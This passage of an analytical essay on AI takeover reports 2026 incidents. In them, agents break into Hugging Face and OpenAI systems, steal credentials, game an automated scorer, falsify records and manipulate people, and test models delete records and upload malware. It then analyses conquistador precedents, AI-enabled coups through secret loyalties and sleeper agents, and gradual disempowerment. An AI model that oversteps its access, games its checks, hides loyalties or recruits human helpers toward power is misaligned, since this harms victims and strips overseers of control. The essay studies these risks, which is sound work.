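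METR's investigation can't confirm this because it didn't cover what happened to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's technical report supports part of it. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to a group of machines in the company's research environment. They read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitors OpenAI's security. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

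OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models compromised "parts of" its research infrastructure. Neither this statement nor the technical report gives the share of the company's compute that was affected. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customers' data.

Russell's sequence of events also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI treats the attack on its own systems as separate from the Hugging Face breach, and says the attack began on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. At least some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

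This is a limited but real example of one group of agents making things easier for the next. The earlier agents passed on access but not goals, so it isn't the misalignment cycle that Apollo Research describes.

Russell is right that OpenAI lost control of some of its computing infrastructure, but the published evidence doesn't show that it was a large part. An independent investigation might find more, because administrator access can be very broad and OpenAI has an obvious reason to play the damage down. However, OpenAI says the agents used this access to work on the test, and doesn't report that they used it to run more copies of themselves. For the growth stage of a takeover, whether agents use their access to run more copies matters more than the exact share of infrastructure they control.

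### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. In each, the company was testing models that it had connected to the internet by mistake, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Hindustan Times describes what they did:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after it had tried to stop and failed.
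- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target, but reached a real one with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

These cases are weaker evidence than the OpenAI breach of what an AI system can do when people try to contain it. They are also weaker evidence of the models' aims, since a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. They do show that a developer can be wrong about how narrow a deployment is. Anthropic thought it was running closed tests, but the models had access to the whole internet.

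In other cases, agents went beyond their instructions without any such mistake. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents have tried to hack government websites. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. AISI recorded 19 attempts by models to manipulate people, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI system that needed human helpers would rely on the same skill.

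In December 2025, slightly before the other incidents, researchers working on ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections. This case looks the most like gathering resources, since mining turns computing power into money, which an escaped AI would need to grow. But it is unclear from these attempts whether the agent had any plan for the money.

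This record contains less about Google and Meta. Pistillo and colleagues say that the incidents of 2026 involved all the leading AI companies, and Google and Meta both took part in a METR review of agents inside AI companies earlier in the year. METR let the companies anonymise non-public information and tried not to invite comparisons between them. Having less information about Google's and Meta's agents therefore doesn't show that those agents behave better.

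It is also hard to say how serious these events were as a group. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak in March. Most of these must have been minor, and publicity after the Hugging Face breach may have led people to report more incidents.

Pistillo and colleagues call the main 2026 incidents the first real cases of bounded loss of control. In Apollo Research's earlier scheme, that category starts at about $1.4 billion in damage. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach suggests a loss on that scale, so under that scheme the breach would probably count only as a deviation.

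That low estimate reflects the agents' goals more than their access. Limiting deployment didn't contain their effects. In most of these cases, the models were being tested inside one company, and the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been used by a customer.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Some people close to the events think the title of the Senate's hearing on the breach, "Rogue AI", gives the wrong impression. In their view, "rogue" suggests a rebellion, when the agents were only too eager to do what OpenAI had asked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were only completing a task and may not have considered their behaviour cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

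METR's investigation a month later supports only part of this. The agents did want a passing score, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. But they knew that they were attacking another company and that they shouldn't be. OpenAI had also asked them for a working attack on a particular program, and they were instead looking for a way to pass without producing one.

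80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that this behaviour arises because models are trained to convince their developers that they have solved a problem, which is not quite the same as being trained to solve it. OpenAI's own review fits this account. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on.

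Calling the agents "rogue" is therefore accurate if it means that they acted without permission, but misleading if it means that they wanted power. They did gain a kind of power, though, by taking administrator access and other people's credentials because these were useful for passing a test. This is a small example of the argument that systems with very different goals might all seek power as a means to achieve them. The same behavior would be more worrying in an agent with a goal that took years to achieve and a reason to keep whatever it gained.

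The word may also make it easier to forget the people responsible. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a campaign group sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but says the lawsuit has no merit.

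### Whether the agents could have kept going

METR had considered how long such agents might last before the breach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (sets of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't make them very robust. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

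The companies had given METR access to their best internal models and the models' written reasoning. But they could withdraw at any time without a public announcement, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

The July breach fits this assessment fairly well. The agents carried out a complex operation for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but they still ran on OpenAI's hardware, within tests that the company could end. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that an agent copied its weights to another machine. After OpenAI's partial response in early July, agents were back on the internet within days. When it later stopped the tests, rebuilt its systems and locked away the models, the agents had nowhere else to run. The overpowering stage depends on whether an AI system can survive when people know about it and want it gone, and these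 agents would have failed to do so.

However, the agents weren't trying to survive, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that they couldn't have. Some ended their own runs to get information for the group. An agent trying to survive would presumably have copied itself elsewhere first and left Hugging Face alone, since the attack was bound to attract attention.

Later assessments are less reassuring. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence might still support the old rating. METR's *Updates* include two reviews of that report and a three-week exercise in October that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

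Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR finding that Anthropic, with help from its internal AI, is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They note that most of the decisive evidence in that assessment was redacted. They also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. These launches are closer to what METR means by an unauthorised deployment than anything the agents did at Hugging Face, but they don't prove that the agents meant to hide.

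Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the breach, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. That may be too pessimistic, since more incidents came to light within months. But the agents had already begun to falsify their records, and OpenAI traced the July attack to them partly because they had left stolen credentials where investigators could find them.

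## Small groups that seized power: the conquistadors and AI-assisted coups

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no reported human helpers. An AI system that tried to take over a whole society would probably need human helpers, or machines that could do their work. History offers a partial test, because small groups have sometimes taken power over very large societies by using the people and institutions already there.

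Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, collected three such cases in a 2020 AI Impacts blog post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He warned that he wasn't a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail. He later read three history books on the subject and concluded that his original claims were right.

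### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way there, Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. He entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520. He retreated to Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, organised a general uprising and came back the next year with an enormous army.

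Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother and agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised that he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, held him hostage for months and then killed him. Pizarro then took the capital with the help of some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish didn't gain complete control until 1572.

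Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports, and had largely succeeded by 1513. His opponents were far richer and more numerous, and in several battles they had more cannons. He had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own force | 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
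| Opponents | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the final assault | An empire much larger than the Aztecs' | Port cities and wealthy empires |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Inca generals and their followers | Local rulers and troops |
| Existing divisions | Subject peoples and old enemies of the Aztecs | A civil war that had just ended | Local conflicts |
| Disease | Smallpox arrived during the war | Smallpox arrived before he did | No part |
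| Result | Conquered the empire | Conquered the empire | Took ports, but not empires |

### Technology, experience and disease

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of this success. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, but they mostly fought with swords, because their guns took two minutes to reload. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he adds that many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some readers think he underrates the horses, since soldiers who had never faced cavalry had no practised way to stop a charge.

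Kokotajlo also imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he suggests that the invaders' experience was also an advantage. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Their opponents had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged them. But the thought experiment doesn't show that experience made the difference. The warriors might also have failed because their neighbours already knew and distrusted them, whereas a stranger could ally with almost anyone.

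Matthew Barnett, who commented on the post, thought disease was far more important than technology or cunning. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cost these empires 90% of their strength, the conquests would still be remarkable. Barnett doubted that a society which had lost 90% of its people could still function as one, because its chain of command would be in ruins. Another reader estimated that Barnett's view implied a loss of 99.9% of the society's power or more. For an empire that starts out 10,000 times stronger than the invaders, the difference is large:

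10,000 × 10% = 1,000 times stronger

10,000 × 0.1% = 10 times stronger

A victory at odds of ten to one is impressive but not unusual.

The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's view. In another discussion of the post, he pointed out that smallpox struck only after Cortés had won allies, captured the emperor and fled Tenochtitlan. It also killed many of those allies, and the final battle was still a hard fight against a huge army. So disease can't explain how Cortés first won allies, although it may explain much of how he won the war and how Spain later kept control.

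Albuquerque conquered less than the other invaders, though his case is the one meant to show that invaders could succeed without an epidemic. This fits a pattern that political scientist Jason Sharman describes. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of his book, Europeans built notable land empires between 1500 and 1800 only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia, they mostly held small coastal footholds.

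British rule in Bengal is a partial exception. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company won largely because the commander of the opposing army, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. Without the help of an epidemic, the company soon controlled the taxes of one of the richest regions in the world.

### Who did the fighting in Mexico

Historians object more fundamentally that a small Spanish force did not conquer Mexico at all. Using the figures for the final assault, the Spanish share of the army was:

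1,000 ÷ 81,000 = 1.2%

1,000 ÷ 201,000 = 0.5%

The historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquistadors' indigenous allies vastly outnumbered them and had political aims of their own. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest on this view as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In later work, as Kirkus Reviews summarises it, Restall gives most of the credit for taking Tenochtitlan to indigenous leaders who had been waiting for a chance to rise against the emperor.

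The archaeologist David Carballo agrees, and in a 2021 blog post for Oxford University Press he calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood". The traditional account comes mostly from Cortés, his soldiers and a writer who interviewed him. Carballo told Discover magazine, for *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, that these were Spanish men glorifying their own story. Indigenous records describe a war in which the Spaniards depended heavily on the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans.

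Kokotajlo can accept most of this. In the discussion after his talk, he said that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. He models conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey by looking like the side that others will obey too. The newcomer can start small, beat one rival at a time and use the allies gained from each victory in the next battle.

The objection weakens any claim that the Spaniards caused the result. If the Aztecs' enemies were ready to revolt, they might have won eventually with a different ally or with none. But they had not won before Cortés arrived, and after the victory Spain broke its treaties with them and took control of the whole region, although the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status. In an AI takeover, who rules afterwards matters at least as much as who does the fighting.

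The three cases show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but they can't show how often such attempts succeed. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He didn't count these as failed conquests, because the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztecs' and the Incas'. HistoryNet treats Spain's overthrow of those two empires as an aberration in the history of European expansion.

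### From the number of AIs to the number of helpers

The conquests fit the three stages of a takeover fairly well. At the start, the invaders had a few hundred people and almost no local resources. During the growth stage, they acquired allies, hostages and supplies, and by the time they could overpower the empire, they were leading a large army. Similarly, a few AI systems might be able to take over without AI ever being widely deployed, but they would need many people to do much of the work.

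Recruiting human helpers would reduce the number of copies a rogue AI needed. At Tenochtitlan there were between 80 and 200 local warriors for each Spaniard. At the same ratio, an AI with 1,000 copies would have between 80,000 and 200,000 helpers. If one accelerator can run one to six human-level copies, 1,000 copies would need between about 170 and 1,000 accelerators. An AI that began with eight accelerators would reach that number after five to seven doublings, compared with 17 to reach a million. Nobody knows whether an AI could recruit at this ratio, but if it did, human helpers could replace much of the hardware it would otherwise need.

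Cortés got those warriors by making agreements with rulers who already had armies. Pizarro got many more people to obey him by controlling one emperor, and the decisive recruit at Plassey was a single general. An AI might therefore need to persuade or deceive far fewer people than end up working for it. The number would depend on how many people follow each leader without asking where the orders come from.

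Almost nobody would knowingly join a war against humanity, but people could also help an AI take over without intending to. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spanish to defeat the Aztecs, not to bring about the three centuries of Spanish rule that followed. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin as a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, but by then its advisers would be giving the important orders. *AI 2027* uses a version of this plot in which two rival governments both rely on their AIs.

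The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain and didn't know how many more Spaniards could come, while humans design AI systems, study them and argue about whether they might rebel. News also travels faster now. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor much as Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor a decade earlier, and the Incas had apparently not learned from the first case. A modern government would know within hours if an AI seized power somewhere else.

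Humans could also switch off an AI's servers if they found them, whereas the Aztecs had to defeat Cortés in battle. On the other hand, the Spaniards were nearly destroyed several times and, unlike an AI, couldn't copy themselves.

An AI takeover would also have to achieve far more than any conquistador did, because it would have to leave no independent power able to reverse it. Nobody has ever conquered the world, even though each victory is supposed to make the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied to this point after his talk that large empires become harder to run because of distance, language and weaker loyalty. An AI would have less trouble with distance and language. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early European expansion depended on local allies, and even more on deference to powerful non-Western states. An AI that deferred to governments in the same way could survive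 for a long time without having taken over.

### Why a coup needs so many people

Coups are a more modern test of whether a small group can seize power. The plotters usually start inside the state they want to control, so they don't have to defeat its whole army. They take a few important places, such as the presidential palace, military headquarters and television stations, and try to convince everyone else that resistance is pointless. They need some soldiers to obey them and most of the others to stay in their barracks. Afterwards, they need officials, police and ordinary workers to keep doing their jobs.

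Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also discussed it that year in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going. If AI could do all of these jobs, a would-be ruler would no longer need those people's support. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

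A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state might insist that military robots put his orders first, despite legal limits on his authority. Loyal systems in government offices could watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda. If workers went on strike in protest, AI could take over their jobs.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the law or their customers while actually serving one person. A plotter could corrupt an entire workforce by compromising the few systems it was copied from. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, who could instruct the systems to be loyal to them without any other human knowing, especially if AI had already replaced their staff.

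Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to plan a coup, design weapons, persuade the public or break into military computers, while nobody else had systems good enough to detect or counter them. This could happen if one company moved far ahead of its rivals, or if a government brought AI development into a single secret project.

### An army with a hidden loyalty

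The route through secret loyalties shows where a coup needs deployment. It starts with a company whose AI does most of its research. The head of the company tells this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next. Everything so far happens through internal deployment.

The company's employees or anybody who tests the models might notice a hidden loyalty, but one that appears only in particular circumstances is hard to find. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a certain signal appears in their input. A company that was far ahead could probably hide a loyalty from inspectors whose AI was much weaker.

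At this point the plot depends on people outside the company, because the armed forces have to buy its systems and put them in robots or drones that can fight without a soldier's approval. If they use the systems only to translate documents or schedule repairs, the hidden loyalty gives the plotter information but no troops. If a person must approve each attack, the plotter still needs that person's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be careful, but think military competition could rush them into using autonomous systems without adequate safeguards.

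A coup might need only a small number of machines. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion often has between several hundred and 1,000 soldiers, so the equivalent might be a few thousand robots, well under 1% of a large country's armed forces. Such a coup could happen even if farms, hospitals and most of the army used no AI. The deployment would be narrow but highly critical, with broad permissions.

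A few battalions are enough only if the rest of the army stays out. Human plotters keep it out through rank, rumours and the impression that they have already won. Thousands of robots suddenly turning on the government might instead draw other units in, because those units would have a clear enemy and little reason to fear punishment from a ruler they had never accepted. The plotter could reduce this risk by also having loyal AI systems in military communications, where they could delay orders or send false ones, but then AI would have to be deployed in a second critical role.

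Holding power would take more than seizing it. The new ruler could rely on officials and workers who kept doing their jobs, as people have done after many coups. If they refused, he would need AI across the government and much of the economy to replace them. So wide deployment may be unnecessary for seizing power but important for keeping it against determined resistance.

Some other routes don't require anyone to buy the company's systems. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might hack into robots that the armed forces had bought from another supplier, but the armed forces would still need to have such robots. The group might instead design and build its own weapons in secret, which would require factories rather than a place in the army. A head of government could also gradually dismantle checks on his power, using AI in government offices but none in the armed forces.

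### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

An AI-assisted coup would not be an AI takeover if the systems did what the plotter wanted, because a person would hold power. Several conclusions about such coups still also apply to AI takeovers. Soldiers and officials who might refuse to serve a dictator might also refuse to serve an AI, and replacing them with machines would remove that obstacle in both cases. A small number of systems in critical positions could be enough for either kind of takeover. An AI with misaligned goals of its own could hide them in much the same way as a secret loyalty, and would be as hard to catch.

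But a human plotter has advantages that a misaligned AI lacks. The head of a company can order a training run, approve a sale to the army and dismiss a suspicious employee. An AI would have to get these things done without its supervisors understanding why. A plotter can also deliberately give every AI the same loyalty, whereas misaligned goals arise by accident and might differ between models. Soldiers who would accept a familiar politician or general as their ruler might not accept an AI. Even a successful coup gives its leader control of only one country, which is far from power over humanity.

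The two kinds of takeover could also be connected. A human plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power and then hand it to him, at a time when he had few humans to supervise them. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep it. One critic of the paper argued that a human coup would therefore make it very easy for AI to seize power on its own behalf. But if AI systems conquered a country and then gave it to the person who asked for it, that would be some evidence that they were not misaligned, because they would have obeyed him when they could have kept power. Even so, a misaligned AI might wait until he had given it more power.

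An AI might also encourage such a person to seize power. It could help an ambitious official or executive to make itself indispensable, much as Cortés helped the enemies of the Aztecs. That person would provide authority, money and access to the armed forces, and would have their own reasons to keep the arrangement secret. Powerful people would more plausibly help an AI if they expected to rule than if it asked them to betray humanity.

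### Whether AI would refuse to help

AI could make coups harder if developers trained it to refuse to take part. A well-trained AI might refuse every illegal order, including those a human soldier may obey out of fear or loyalty to his commander. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in this refusal and to test their systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised company couldn't control all of it.

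The Hugging Face breach gives some reason for doubt, because the agents took part even though they recognised the attack as unethical. Models with all their usual safeguards might behave better.

Human soldiers don't always refuse either, as the many successful coups show, but they have different families, beliefs and fears, so a plotter can't be sure who will disobey. Copies of one model are much more alike. A whole robot force might refuse if one copy would, but a plotter could also test a copy in private and, if it obeyed, know in advance that the rest would too. Buying robots from several suppliers would restore some of that uncertainty, unless the suppliers had used the same compromised AI to build their systems.

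## Gradual disempowerment, which does need wide deployment

Some researchers worry less about a coup than about a loss of power that nobody plans, in which people hand over work to AI one task at a time until they have little say in anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the best-known version of this argument. In its scenario, no AI system has to escape or deceive its developer. Companies, governments and ordinary people keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better, and eventually they can't reverse the result.

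If AI systems ended up with the power, the outcome would still count as a takeover, because people would have approved each step but nobody would have decided to give up so much in total.

### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because the systems can't function without them, which is also what makes coups difficult. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more than voting or boycotts and is easier to overlook, because no society has ever been without it.

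In the United States, pay for work amounts to about 60% of national output, and consumer spending to about 70%, so people make and buy most of what the economy produces. If AI did all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their say over what the economy produces.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might become better than people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appeared. Companies that kept people in charge would then lose business to companies that didn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the shift of control to AI as a series of small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI to keep up.

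People might lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important tasks could be done in ways that drift from what people want, even while workers still have their jobs.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. But AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on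 the character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading, but it shows that a pattern can persist partly because AI reproduces it easily.

The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

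### A state that no longer needs its citizens

An invented country shows how this could happen to a government. At first it raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20 from taxes on companies. Twenty years later AI does most of the work, and the government raises 200 units, of which only 20 come from people. Suppose that in each period half the population stops working and spending in protest. Leaving aside any effect on company taxes, the government loses:

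Before: half of 80 ÷ 100 = 40% of its revenue

After: half of 20 ÷ 200 = 5% of its revenue

Citizens may be richer than before, since the government has twice as much to spend. But a protest that would once have forced the government to negotiate now costs it relatively little.

The government would also depend less on soldiers and police, because machines would replace people who might refuse orders, as in an AI-assisted coup. Automated surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it grew. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might need AI to understand those laws.

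None of this forces a government to mistreat its citizens, but it would have less to lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens need. Norway is an exception to the pattern, because it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. That supports acting early, though it also suggests that a country's institutions can survive when its government needs less tax from its people.

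The citizens might ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace their wages, but they would then depend on a state that didn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be protecting their economic position by relying more on politics. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters who got their news from AI might come to see the change as progress.

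These connections could also help people, since a healthy state can restrain companies and a healthy culture can restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, because the incentive to replace people affects all three at once.

Even so, a population can be dependent without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. In the invented country, disempowerment would become permanent when voters could no longer elect a government able to undo the changes.

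### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, had already described two related outcomes in *What failure looks like*, an essay on LessWrong. In one, AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want. Counting reported crimes is much easier than telling whether the police are preventing crime. An AI-run police force that learned by trial and error might at first reduce complaints by solving crimes, but later by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complained. Similarly, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers.

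For a while, people would correct these problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex to correct without more AI, which would have measurable targets of its own. Many people would be getting richer, and there might be no moment when everybody agreed that something had gone wrong.

In the other outcome, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence would try to score well because good performance earns it more responsibility. Such systems would be useful and harmless as long as society could recover from losing them. Once it no longer could, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause a few to fail, which would disrupt others and give the rest a reason to stop cooperating. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

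The correlation is what makes it so dangerous. Suppose that ten essential services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is:

0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

If all ten depend on AI systems that would stop cooperating under the same conditions, the chance could be close to 1%. Such a failure could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order, find that nothing happens, and then discover that their emergency response relied on the same systems.

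Both outcomes require AI to be running much of society already. If one police force used AI that pursued a badly chosen goal, journalists and courts could expose the problem, but they couldn't keep up if most institutions did the same, especially if they used such AI in their own work. A simultaneous failure of AI systems is irreversible only if people can no longer run essential services without them. If AI ran only a tenth of the power stations, engineers from the others could take over.

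Christiano assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI" in his essay. He says this becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and that with very fast progress the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory. Karnofsky also links wide deployment to slower progress in his story with many AIs.

### Whether owners, voters and the law would keep control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, accepts that people could lose their wages but doubts that humans as a whole would lose control. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, he points out that somebody will own the AI companies. The income would go to those owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

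Presidents and company heads would also keep their formal authority, and could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose it. Davidson therefore expects a few humans to end up with the power unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that every human losing power even though developers have solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

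Kulveit replied that people can keep a title after losing the power that went with it. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who once had a large say in those taxes and now has almost none. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. The English beheaded Charles I, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later monarchs had good reason to give way. The objection is fair, and it makes the example look more like an ordinary takeover. But the example still shows that formal authority can survive for centuries with little real power.

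Ownership has a similar weakness, because it depends on a state to enforce property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if AI did all the work.

Much of the dispute is about whom a well-behaved AI would obey. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, the president would become something like a dictator, and Kulveit expects other people would resist. If it served the government as an institution, it might keep the institution running with no human in real control. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that they might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI took over. Rivals would then be under pressure to accept similar terms. Some leaders might well accept such a bargain, but everyone would lose power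 only if nearly all leaders did.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several competing groups of countries. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, and they accept that it spends some resources on its own projects. Cautious people keep some control by investing, but their share shrinks. This scenario depends even more clearly on wide deployment, because it results from the choices of a huge number of users.

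Legal scholars have given a simpler reply. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, accepts that AI might come to control much of the economy but notes that humans could still vote and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a world where this protection fails. In that world, robots become legal persons in 2030, then do most of the work and buying, and finally make up most of the electorate. But humans would first have to give them the vote, and could refuse. It is harder to answer the concern that humans might keep the vote but no longer understand what their government does.

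*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that the power of autonomous AI doesn't come from the law and can bypass the state. This seems overstated for now, since AI companies need permits for their data centres and courts to enforce their contracts.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that people would fight back. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union cushioning job losses and China's Communist Party keeping tight control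 over how people use AI.

These differences matter because a country whose people had kept control might help others regain it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind economically, and that the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least influence.

Whether resistance worked would depend partly on which jobs AI took over first. As Jedlička notes, Kulveit and colleagues assume that automated security forces would prevent a revolution. But if AI took over office jobs years before it took over policing, millions of people would have a grievance while the government still needed human police to control them.

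### Whether AI in a few institutions would be enough

If institutions serve people because they need people, then people should keep much of their influence as long as AI is confined to a few sectors. In finance, for example, AI could make every trade and loan, too quickly for anyone to follow, and so decide which companies grew. But people would still earn wages and run the power stations, and a government could close the markets.

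The media are a harder case, because persuasion could stop people from using the influence they have. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that recommendation systems and AI-generated content shape public understanding faster than governments can respond. Money isn't essential for this kind of influence either. Kulveit says that right-wing debate in the United States, and even the views of Elon Musk, are affected by anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who often have very little money. To disempower humanity permanently, though, AI would have to keep nearly everyone misled indefinitely, including people whose own experience contradicted what they read.

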